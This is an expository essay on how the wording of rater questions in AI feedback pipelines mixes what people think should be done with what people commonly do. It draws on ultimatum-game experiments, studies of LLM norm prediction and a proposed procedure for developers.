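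Drift is also hard to see because most labels don't change. When p<sub>should</sub> and p<sub>do</sub> are equal, *s* has no effect. Across the 150 everyday behaviours in the 2025 survey by Eriksson and colleagues, ratings of how appropriate and how common a behaviour is had a correlation of 0.84, so the two questions will often have similar answers. A test set of 100 pairs of replies might have 95 with equal probabilities and five with the example's 0.8 and 0.3. If *s* fell from 1 to 0.4, the average share of raters who choose A would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, although on the five pairs where approval and practice conflict it would fall from 80% to 50%.

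The same formula applies when raters switch from giving their own view to predicting what others prefer. If 80% of raters personally prefer A but only 30% expect most people to prefer it, the ranking flips when more than 60% of raters answer with their prediction.

### A test for drift

None of the studies above reports a value of *s* for a working feedback pipeline. Existing data are unlikely to supply one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used feedback datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice and often do not record when each rating was made. Repeated ratings alone would not be enough, because a rater can misread a question the same way each time.

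A developer could measure drift directly by asking both questions about the same items at regular intervals:

1. Choose a fixed set of items on which the two norms are known to part. Bear and Knobe's list suggests some topics, such as lying and cheating in exams, where people's estimates of the average are far from their ideal. Add some items on which the norms agree, as a comparison.
2. Divide the raters at random into three groups. One group answers "Should people do this?", another answers "Do most people do this?", and the third answers the pipeline's ordinary question, such as "Is this acceptable?" Mix the items into the normal work so that raters do not treat them as a test.
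3. Work out where the ordinary answers lie between the other two: *s* = (ordinary − do) / (should − do).
4. Repeat with the same items and newly drawn groups, for example every month.

These invented results show how the test would distinguish drift from a change of opinion. Each percentage is the share of raters who answer yes about an action that most people approve of but few do.

| | "Should" group | "Do" group | Ordinary question | *s* |
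|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0.8 |
| June, if raters read the ordinary question differently | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.5 |
| June, if raters' opinion of the action has changed | 65% | 30% | 58% | 0.8 |

In both versions of June, the developer would see more raters answer no to the ordinary question. The developer would need the comparison groups to tell whether the raters had changed how they read the question or changed their opinion.

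The "should" group could also drift. If its members start to infer what is right from what is common, the share who say yes will fall below 80%, which will look like a change in public opinion. To check, the developer could ask people who have never worked on the project the "should" question. If 80% of them say yes, the change probably happened among the raters and not in society.

To detect a fall from 70% to 55% on a single item, by the statistical standards of the previous section, the developer would need about 160 raters to answer the ordinary question on each occasion. Averaging over several items would require fewer raters. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that even a small set of repeated items can show whether ratings are valid.

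The developer can extend the test to the other kind of drift by asking one group of raters for their own view and another what most raters would say. If ordinary answers move towards the predictions, a bonus for agreeing with other raters is an obvious possible cause. The developer could then stop paying the bonus to a randomly chosen half of the raters and see whether their labels move back towards their own views.

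## When the actor, the learner or the rater is an AI

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged what other people do. Raters in a feedback pipeline judge what an AI should do, and they usually know that an AI will learn from their answers. Sometimes an AI does the rating instead. Each of these differences can change the labels even if the question stays the same.

### Splitting money on someone's behalf

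Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the coordination game to test whether people apply the same norms to an AI as to a person. In their first experiment, 1,153 British adults rated the eleven ways to divide £10 in the dictator game. Half read that a person made the split, and half read that this person had left the decision to a language model. Participants could earn £0.50 for giving the most common rating among people who had read the same version.

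The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing. The 1,505 American participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer when both players were people, when a language model made the offer, or when a language model decided whether to accept it.

The table shows how much the average rating, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, changed when a language model replaced a person. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven amounts.

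| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model makes the split (dictator game) | Model rejects a person's offer | Person rejects a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21* | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20* | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | 0.05 | 0.12* |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15* |
| 10 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.17* |

The paper prints the figure at the top of the second column as −0.010, which must be a misprint, because the confidence interval beside it runs from −0.152 to −0.049 and another table in the paper gives the gap as 0.100.

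In the dictator game, an equal split received the highest average rating whether a person or a model made it, so people had the same idea of the best action for both. But they rated the model lower than the person for eight of the eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving £7. They may have objected to leaving the decision to a machine and not just to greed, since an equal split is not greedy and the model's rating for it was lower by almost as much as for giving £4. The experiment did not test how people rate someone who leaves the decision to another human, which would have shown whether they objected to AI or to delegating.

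Participants did not rate rejecting an offer as significantly less appropriate when a model did it than when a person did. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people do not object to machines enforcing fairness. The evidence for this is weaker than for the dictator game. Ratings for rejecting the lowest offers were about 0.1 lower when a model did it, and the researchers had planned the second experiment with somewhat less power to detect small effects than the first. Participants also found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer if the offer came from a model, perhaps because the model was giving away the money of the person it acted for.

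All these ratings are normative expectations, because participants earned money for matching one another. What people do to an AI may be different. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found that people made choices that reduced payoffs when their partner was an AI, in all five games tested. In the ultimatum game, people demanded a higher offer from a language model before accepting. Yet Niszczota and Antoniou's participants did not think it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model. If both results hold, an AI partner changes what people do without changing what they approve of. But the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers.

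The dictator game results give developers a reason to be wary of training chatbots on judgments about people. Social Chemistry 101 records what raters think of human conduct, so a chatbot trained on it would learn rules that people may not apply to chatbots in the same way.

### Rules for other people's cars

People may also want an AI to follow one rule in general and another when it works for them. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). According to Niszczota and Antoniou's summary of the findings, people agree that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if this would save more lives, but would not want to own such a car.

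In the grid from the first section, approving of the rule answers "What should one do?" and refusing to buy the car answers "What would you do?" A person can give both answers honestly. A student might think that chatbots should refuse to write people's essays and still prefer the chatbot that writes hers. A rater who follows OpenAI's 2022 instruction to choose the output she would "rather receive" reports what she prefers but not what she thinks chatbots should do. If all raters shared the student's views and followed this instruction, the developer would train a chatbot to write people's essays even though the raters think it should refuse.

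### People who know they are training an AI

People also behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. In the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round they accepted or rejected an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10, half the time from an AI and half the time from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

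The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other group did. Both groups accepted fair offers about equally often. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

Participants in the training group might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment with 335 people, the researchers therefore told one group that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to meet the AI, and both did so more often than the control group. The published test statistics imply a difference from the control group of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

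Participants gave up little money to be fair. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or 0.6 cents on average. People might be less principled if more money were at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift in five experiments. The researchers also invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a new habit.

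### Did the choices become statements of "ought"?

A choice in the ultimatum game normally shows what a player would do, but a player who rejects $3 because she wants an AI to learn fairness is expressing something closer to what people should do. The second experiment supports this interpretation, because people changed their choices even when only others would benefit.

Other findings fit less well with the idea that people rejected offers to teach the AI. They kept rejecting offers after it had stopped learning. WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* reports that the results were also similar when participants knew that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, so teaching it would have helped none of them. The researchers did not ask about motives. Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may have followed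 a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The picture of a webcam may also have made some of them feel watched.

Participants also did not know how the AI would learn. Some may have imagined an AI that tries to keep as much money as possible and studies how little people will accept. Rejecting $3 would then be a bargaining move and would give little information about what is right.

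A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), makes bargaining a less likely explanation. Participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. Some would later make offers to this AI themselves, so accepting low offers would have earned them money right away and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is evidence against calculated self-interest, but a person can also decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair treatment.

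The choices probably moved towards what people consider fair, whether or not those making them meant to express a view on fairness. To check, researchers could ask another group which offers people *should* reject, and see whether training brings people's choices closer to those answers.

The shift matters most to a developer who wants data on what people commonly do. Suppose a company films drivers in the littered garage to teach a robot how people there treat handbills. If a sign says the footage will train a robot, more drivers may take their handbills home, and the company would then overestimate how many usually do.

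### What raters believe the AI can do

A rater's view of what an AI should do can depend on how well she thinks the AI will do it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a poor driver should take the longer one.

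Suppose taking the short road safely is worth 10 points, the long road 6, and a fall from the cliff −50. If a rater thinks the car will fall with probability *f*, the short road is worth 10 × (1 − *f*) − 50 × *f* = 10 − 60*f* on average. It is better than the long road only if *f* is below 4/60, or about 6.7%. A rater who puts the risk at 1% will choose the short road, and one who puts it at 10% will choose the long road. Their labels differ because they disagree about what the car will do, even though they value speed and safety equally.

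Dandekar and colleagues build this into the usual formula for raters' choices:

P(path 1 over path 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(A<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>2</sub>)))

A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> measure how good the moves on each path are compared with what the AI would otherwise do, including what is likely to happen afterwards. The number α is higher for raters who choose the better path more consistently. In this model, A depends on how the rater imagines the AI will act, whereas earlier models of this type calculated A for an AI that will act perfectly from then on.

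To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster, riskier drive and a slower, safer one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

Raters who had seen the crash preferred the safer drives more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the more cautious average answer. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study does not show which video changed people's preferences. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and less certain raters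 might respond differently.

The "descriptive" question in the paper's title is whether raters' beliefs affect their labels, and the "normative" question is which beliefs they ought to hold. Neither refers to a social norm. The answer to the normative question is roughly that raters should imagine the best AI the training can actually produce. In a simulation on a simple grid with a cliff, the trained AI usually did best when the simulated rater was right about how often the AI would move at random. In the one clear exception, an AI that moved at random 10% of the time did better with a rater who assumed perfect play (3.11 points on average) than with one who knew the true figure (1.47).

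The same thing could happen with chatbots. A rater who thinks that a chatbot often invents medical facts may prefer "see a doctor" to a diagnosis, and may change her mind when she learns that the chatbot is usually right. Her label answers the "should" question both times, so this is not label drift. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an AI's known limits, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. Seeing what the AI commonly does might in time also affect what raters find acceptable.

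### AI raters that predict human ratings

When developers replace human raters with a language model, they can ask it explicitly for one kind of norm. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict what people find appropriate. The study used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. 555 American participants had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for each combination.

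GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings were. Three other models from 2025 did almost as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because participants gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average. Suppose five people honestly rate whistling on a bus 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The average is 4, so four of the five count as wrong, even if all of them know what most people think. A model that answers 4 beats those four without necessarily understanding the norm any better. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard. That may be true of whistling on a bus, but the foreign-born students in Krupka and colleagues' tipping study gave different answers for themselves and for others. A fairer test would pay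 people to guess the average too.

The models were still accurate by any standard. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings. Its worst errors were large, however:

| Behaviour | GPT-4.5's estimate | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
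| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

The four models' errors were also correlated, so averaging several AI raters would not remove them.

Models can also agree with one another more than people do. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* compared guesses by workers and by 11 older models about how many people would agree with a rule. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.16 among the models and −0.03 among the workers. All 11 models' answers were closest to those of people under 40, unmarried and without children. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers also depended on how the five-option scale was laid out. They were 1.7 to 1.9 steps from the workers' most common answer when the model was given only the options, and 0.5 to 0.7 steps away when it was given them in a table with descriptions.

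### What a model reports when the question is loose

If a question does not specify which kind of norm it is about, a language model may blend what is usual with what is ideal, or treat one as evidence of the other. The rest of the prompt affects which it does.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, adapted the experiments on human judgments of what is "normal", which people tend to place between the average and the ideal. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, for the ideal amount, and for the first number that came to mind. These are five of the 36 topics:

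| | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Lies told in a week | 8.46 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Nightly sleep, in hours | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 67.3% | 0% | 3.35% |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |

GPT-4 clearly distinguished the average from the ideal when the question named one of them. The first number was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 topics (p = 0.033), which the researchers take as a bias towards the ideal.

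The last column suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-4 gave a number near 3 for most topics, even answering 3.7 for calories per day. The ideal is below the average for 30 of the 36 topics, so low numbers will usually be on the ideal side. A program that always answered "3" would have been on the ideal side for 26 topics, two more than GPT-4.

In a second experiment, the researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, each with a grade. Better grades went to people with more hours in one version and fewer hours in another. GPT-4 estimated the average accurately in both, but its first number shifted towards the better grades. A habit of choosing small numbers cannot explain this, because the shift changed direction with the grades. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) report similar shifts for real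 topics, including public health and economic trends, and conclude that such answers are partly descriptive and partly prescriptive.

Instructions can also change which norm a model applies when it judges people. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models whether a person was good or bad after helping, or refusing to help, someone else. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing them. The models disagreed about refusing to help people with a bad reputation. When the researchers told several models that the aim was to maximise cooperation, those models moved towards condemning any refusal, whatever the other person's reputation.

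In *Exploit or conform?* (November 2026), Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart show how a model can turn a judgement about what people should do into a claim about what people do. They gave three recent open-weight models (Qwen 3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer) a question from a user who has to choose whether to cooperate with another person. If both cooperate, each gains $2.25. If only one does, that person gains $1.50 and the other gains $3. If neither does, they get nothing.

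If the other person cooperates with probability *p*, the user can expect 2.25*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) dollars if she cooperates and 3*p* dollars if she does not. The two are equal when *p* = 2/3, so someone who cares only about money should cooperate if she thinks the other person is less than two-thirds likely to do so, and otherwise let the other person bear the cost.

The prompt gave the percentage of the community who believe it is *good* to cooperate, which is information about an injunctive norm, rather than this probability. But as the percentage rose, the models generally recommended cooperating less. With the plainest prompt, they stopped recommending it at around 67%, the point at which cooperating is no longer worthwhile if everyone who approves of it also does it. They seem to have used what people approve of to predict what people would do.

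The pattern reversed when the prompt added that the user cared about money, acting consistently with her stated beliefs and agreeing with the community. The models then generally recommended cooperating more as more of the community approved of it. They were partly just following the prompt, which now included the user's wish to conform. In another game, where cooperating always costs more than it brings in, the models still almost never recommended cooperating under most prompts.

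An AI rater could make the same mistake with information about a chatbot's users. Suppose a developer tells it that 70% of users think people should take their handbills home, and asks which of two replies to the driver is better. The rater could treat the 70% as a standard the reply should meet, or as a forecast that most drivers will keep the floor clean. If it treats the figure as a forecast, it could conclude that one more handbill will do little harm.

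## Which question a feedback pipeline should ask

Suppose a user tells a chatbot: "I'm skipping work tomorrow to go to a concert. Write a text telling my manager I have food poisoning." In reply A, the chatbot writes the text. In reply B, it declines to write the lie and offers to draft a short-notice request for a day off. A developer who wants a hundred raters to compare the two replies could word the question in six ways. The numbers in this table are invented.

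| Question | Raters whose answer favours A | What a model trained on the answers learns |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you prefer? | 70 | What raters would like to receive |
| Which reply should the assistant give? | 45 | What raters think is right for an assistant |
| Which reply do most people think the assistant should give? | 75 | What raters believe about public opinion |
| If a friend asked for this text, would most people write it? | 90 | What raters believe about common behaviour |
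| Does reply A break the rule "Do not write messages meant to deceive someone"? | 5 | How raters apply the developer's rule |
| The "should" question and the "would most people" question, asked separately | 45 and 90 | Two separate predictions |

The same hundred people could give all these answers without contradicting themselves. Under the reward model formula from the first section, A would lead by 2.20 if the developer asked about friends and trail by 2.94 if the question were about the rule. A developer who asked the two questions separately would still have to decide how to use each answer before getting a ranking.

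"Which reply should the assistant give?" is the best default question for a chatbot that has to choose between these replies, because raters then judge that same choice. The other questions suit narrower purposes.

### What raters prefer and what an assistant should do

The preference question needs no explanation and works well when the choice affects only the user. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that AI should satisfy people's preferences, but accept it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In such tasks people can usually weigh cost against quality, or time against comfort, so a single score can represent what they want. A developer could reasonably ask raters which of two honest requests for a day off they prefer.

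The false excuse also affects the manager and whoever covers the shift. In a similar example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but they might answer differently if they considered the law and the authors' interests.

Preferences can also conflict with what the same people say they want from AI. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people say they value honesty and accuracy but tend to reward replies that agree with them. Some of the 70 raters who prefer A might therefore object to an assistant that writes lies on request. For tone or length, a good argument for asking what raters prefer is that adults are entitled to choose what they use, and that a developer who overrules them is being paternalistic. But that entitlement does not give the user a right to deceive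 the manager.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose chatbot should behave like a good assistant. They argue that raters already judge replies this way, and they call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater who picks the "more helpful" reply is judging it by the standard of helpfulness, and it may not be the reply she would want for herself.

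In their description, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It also respects other people and the values behind a request, which may matter more than the request itself. For the false excuse, leaving the choice to the user favours A, while respect for the manager favours B, so two raters who accept the same ideal could still choose different replies.

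Raters may apply different standards when they answer the "should" question. Two raters may choose the same answer, one because lying is wrong and the other because the company could get into legal trouble. The developer can reduce this problem by telling raters which considerations count and asking for a reason with each answer. If many raters mention legal trouble, the developer can ask a lawyer to assess the legal risk and tell raters to ignore it.

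Asking raters for their own views has the advantage of including the 45 people who favour A in the data, but small panels can misrepresent how opinion is divided. If 45% of a population favour A, a random panel of five will still have a majority for A about 41% of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. They cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts.

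A large panel can still misjudge harm to other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their answers will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected or, in some cases, giving them a veto, as with copyright holders. Similar weighting is harder to justify here. If managers had a veto, reply B would probably win whatever anyone else thought, so the developer would decide the answer by choosing who has the veto.

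### What most people think

A developer may want to ask raters about other people's views because it is cheap. One well-informed rater can describe the opinions of a large group, whereas a survey needs many members of that group. Coyne notes that some raters may be good at detecting what a community believes. Asking about others may also help when people are reluctant to admit their own view, as some would be if asked whether they approve of lying to an employer. The developer can check raters' guesses against a survey and pay for accuracy.

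The drawback is that raters may misjudge public opinion, as the Saudi husbands did. In the table, 75 raters expect most people to favour writing the excuse, but only 45 favour it themselves, so a model trained on their guesses could be wrong about what most people favour.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes one way such mistakes could arise. People usually mention only their first choice. Suppose half the public most wants the assistant to write the excuse and the other half most wants it to refuse outright. Everyone's second choice is for it to decline and offer to draft an honest request. Someone who hears only first choices won't learn that this compromise has support, and may conclude that the public wants one extreme or the other. Leibo and colleagues did not test this theoretical model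 on raters.

A developer can partly correct for misperceptions by surveying the public on a sample of prompts. If raters' guesses are about 30 points too high on 50 surveyed prompts about lying, the developer could lower raters' guesses on similar prompts by the same amount. This assumes that raters make the same mistake on all of these prompts, but raters who overestimate tolerance for lying to employers could underestimate tolerance for lying to spare a friend's feelings.

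### What most people do

Asking raters what people do is the right choice when a model has to imitate or predict people. A company might want a simulated employee for training managers, or a forecast of how many staff will call in sick after a cup final. A simulated workforce that never lied would be useless for either purpose. Leibo and colleagues make the related point that a model standing in for a population in social science needs to give answers as varied as that population's.

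An assistant trained on the same labels would be dangerous because it would copy common faults. Kazeev and Phan give the example of bribery. Where people treat bribes as an ordinary way of getting things done, a model that followed local preferences would be under pressure to help users arrange them. The excuse is a milder case, but if 90% of people would write the text for a friend, a model trained to do what most people do would write it too.

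Developers can still learn something about what people find appropriate from how people commonly behave. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello", although another word would work just as well. Leibo and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm when people across much of society habitually encourage it or discourage the alternative.

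This definition suggests another wording: "Would most people criticise an assistant that wrote this text?" Raters would still be predicting what people do, in this case whether they disapprove. Their answers could differ sharply from their predictions about friends, because most people might write the text for a friend and still criticise a company whose chatbot wrote it for anyone who asked. Developers could check these predictions against how people react to real replies.

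A model could accurately predict what people criticise even if the criticism was unfair. Leibo and colleagues themselves stress that norms can be arbitrary and can keep bad behaviour in place. A developer in a country where people criticise women for working outside the home would have to decide whether the assistant should share that disapproval.

Their theory also implies that raters need to know the setting. The food-poisoning text would be harmless in a comedy script and absurd from an employer's helpdesk. Leibo and colleagues point out that chatbots often have much less information about a conversation's context than the people they talk to. If raters know that the text is for a comedy but the model has no access to that information, the model could learn to write such texts for everyone.

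### Written rules and the people who write them

A developer who has already decided how the assistant should behave can ask raters whether a reply breaks a written rule. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to jurors, who apply the law as the court explains it even if they disagree with it, whereas voters say what they want. Röttger and colleagues consider this approach necessary for social media companies, which have to apply one policy to millions of posts. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

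Rules also make disagreement easier to interpret. If raters disagree, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer can correct either problem.

No rule covers every case, though. "Do not write messages meant to deceive someone" forbids the false excuse, but it also forbids an invitation that lures a friend to a surprise party. A rater who allows the invitation is making an exception based on her own sense of what is reasonable. The developer can add an exception for harmless surprises, but raters must then judge what counts as harmless.

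Balagopalan and colleagues recommend violation labels ("Does this reply break the rule?") over feature labels ("Is this text deceptive?") if the model will have to judge whether rules were broken. By their standard, even Röttger and colleagues' question about the criteria for hate speech is factual, because raters decide whether a post fits a definition rather than whether it violates a policy. As with the pet code, a developer who wants every deceptive text flagged may still prefer the stricter feature labels.

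Written rules leave the moral decision to the people who write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Here, that would include employers as well as chatbot users. They expect people to agree on a few principles more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. If real negotiations are impractical, they suggest working out what people would agree to. Where an AI system has little effect on outsiders, they see no great loss if each group uses a system that follows the group's own standards.

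Kazeev and Phan reply that negotiation can go wrong, since a fair procedure may simply endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. They propose minimum requirements that no negotiation can weaken. An AI should be competent, but always within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People could adapt it to their own values as long as it meets those requirements.

Even with the floor, somebody at the company has to decide how much spin to allow. Kazeev and Phan would let a model draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. An invented illness looks more like the testimonial, so their rule seems to favour reply B. But they also accept that an AI has to compromise on how strictly it enforces honesty, because users will abandon an assistant that scolds them.

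Another objection to relying on negotiation is that people may never agree. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) rejects the assumption that rational people's values will eventually converge. If the paper is right, more labels or longer discussions might still leave the public split 45 to 55 over the excuse. Leibo and colleagues favour letting communities adjust their own AI systems, so one assistant might write the excuse while another declined. That approach suits matters such as humour and tone better than the excuse, because the manager would receive the lie whichever community's assistant wrote it.

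### Splitting one judgment into several

Asking raters separately what the assistant should do and what most people do lets a model learn about common behaviour without treating it as a standard. The chatbot could tell the user that many people call in sick when they are well, and still decline to write the text. More broadly, Coyne recommends that developers divide the rater's task into parts and choose the question, raters and checks for each part. As Coyne notes, even "helpfulness" combines correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and some experiments have found that rating aspects separately works better than asking for one overall rating.

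Coyne chooses among the possible roles for raters by asking what would make an answer correct. Raters should supply evidence about the correct dose of a medicine, because it does not depend on anybody's opinion. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so raters should supply evidence about the community. When reasonable people continue to disagree and no independent standard settles a question, either the designers or a representative group of the public should decide.

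Applied to the false excuse, these criteria might give the following division:

| Part of the judgment | What makes an answer correct | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text say anything false? | The facts | Anyone who has read the user's request |
| Would users find reply B insulting? | Users' opinions | A representative sample of users |
| Should the assistant write the text at all? | People disagree about this | The designers, or a representative group of the public |
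| Should the reply be chatty or formal? | Nothing beyond taste | The designers |

Coyne also considers cases where the designers and the public both have a claim to decide. Companies own their products and have a reputation to protect, which favours the designers, particularly on style. Leaving decisions with the designers also makes it clear who is responsible for any harm. But decisions that greatly affect the public are more legitimate if the public has a say. Coyne would therefore let the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, even though the question has a factual answer.

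These criteria work less well for lying. Some philosophers think the wrongness of a lie is a fact, others think it depends on a community's standards, and others reject both views. A developer would have to take a side before knowing which row of the table applied. Coyne acknowledges that the choice is effectively metaethical, meaning that it depends on what moral judgments are about.

The developer also has to combine the separate scores. Suppose a reward model gives reply A 0.9 for usefulness and 0.2 for honesty, and reply B 0.5 and 0.9. B wins by 0.70 to 0.55 if the two scores count equally, but A wins by 0.76 to 0.58 if usefulness counts for 80%. Coyne answers that a single overall rating already contains such weights, although nobody has stated them. With separate ratings, the developer can at least choose the weights openly, and other people can criticise them.

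### A procedure for developers

The arguments and experiments above suggest six steps. No study has tested the whole procedure, and several steps are inferences from research on other tasks.

1. **State what the model is for.** A model may have to advise users, enforce a policy, describe public opinion or predict behaviour. Röttger and colleagues urge developers to choose between recording a range of views and applying one view consistently, because a dataset that attempts neither has no clear use. This step rests on argument rather than on tests.

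2. **Name the actor and the reference group.** "Is this acceptable?" could refer to the employee who lies, a friend who helps or a chatbot that helps anyone who asks. A question about "most people" should also specify which people, such as employed adults in Britain. Experiments with money games and tipping show that both details can change people's answers. Applying this to chatbot feedback is an inference.

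3. **Choose the question and explain it.** For the false excuse, a developer might write: "An adult asks a general-purpose chatbot for this text. Should the chatbot write it? Give your own view, even if you think most people would disagree." The instructions should include an example in which the "should" and "do" answers differ. Evidence from hate-speech labelling and the driving game suggests that detailed instructions or training affect answers more than a change of a few words. Nobody has tested this particular wording.

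4. **Choose payment and checks that fit the question.** The recommendations in this table are mostly inferences from how the incentives work, not results from tests on real raters.

| Question | Suitable payment and checks | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own preference or "should" judgment | Flat pay, repeated items, factual questions that catch inattentive raters | Bonuses for matching other raters or the designers |
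| What most people think | A bonus for accuracy, checked against a separate survey of the group | Bonuses for matching other raters' guesses |
| What most people do | A bonus for accuracy, checked against records of behaviour | Checks against what people say is right |
| Whether a reply breaks a rule | Comparison with answers that the rule's authors have explained | Treating the majority as correct when many raters may have misread the rule |

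5. **Try the question on a small group.** Developers should ask these raters what they thought the question meant. They should also show the two replies in a different order to different raters, to catch people who always pick the first. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for answers that people give without having any real opinion, which survey researchers call "non-attitudes". When surveys add an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change dramatically, so raters should have the option of saying they have no view. These methods have a long record in survey research but a much shorter one in AI training.

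6. **Record the question with the answers.** The record should include the exact wording, instructions, payment, date, reference group and the percentage who gave each answer. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to publish their labelling questions, say which uses the labels suit and warn about uses they don't. They also advise companies that buy or reuse a model to ask for this information. Disclosure cannot improve a label, but it lets other people see that a model trained on "Which do you prefer?" has not learned what raters think is right.

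The date matters because opinions change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose personal assistants keep a running estimate of their values. At each step the assistant updates its estimate *M* using the person's current values *V*:

new *M* = (1 − λ) × old *M* + λ × *V*

A small λ means the assistant learns slowly. Suppose a person's tolerance for white lies rises from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale and stays there. With λ = 0.1, the assistant's estimate reaches only about 53 after ten updates. In the simulation, the assistant also pulls the person back towards its outdated estimate, which can leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They assumed this pull in their model, so the simulation shows what would follow from it but not how strong it is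 in reality. A set of labels that nobody updates is like an assistant with λ = 0, which is a reason to ask the question again every few years.

### What it would cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and pays 20 cents per answer. Five raters per prompt would cost $10,000, and fifty would cost $100,000. A cheaper plan is to start with five and choose 500 important prompts on which they disagree. Another 45 raters for each of these would add $4,500. Asking 50 different people what most people do, for each of the same 500 prompts, would add $5,000, bringing the total to $19,500.

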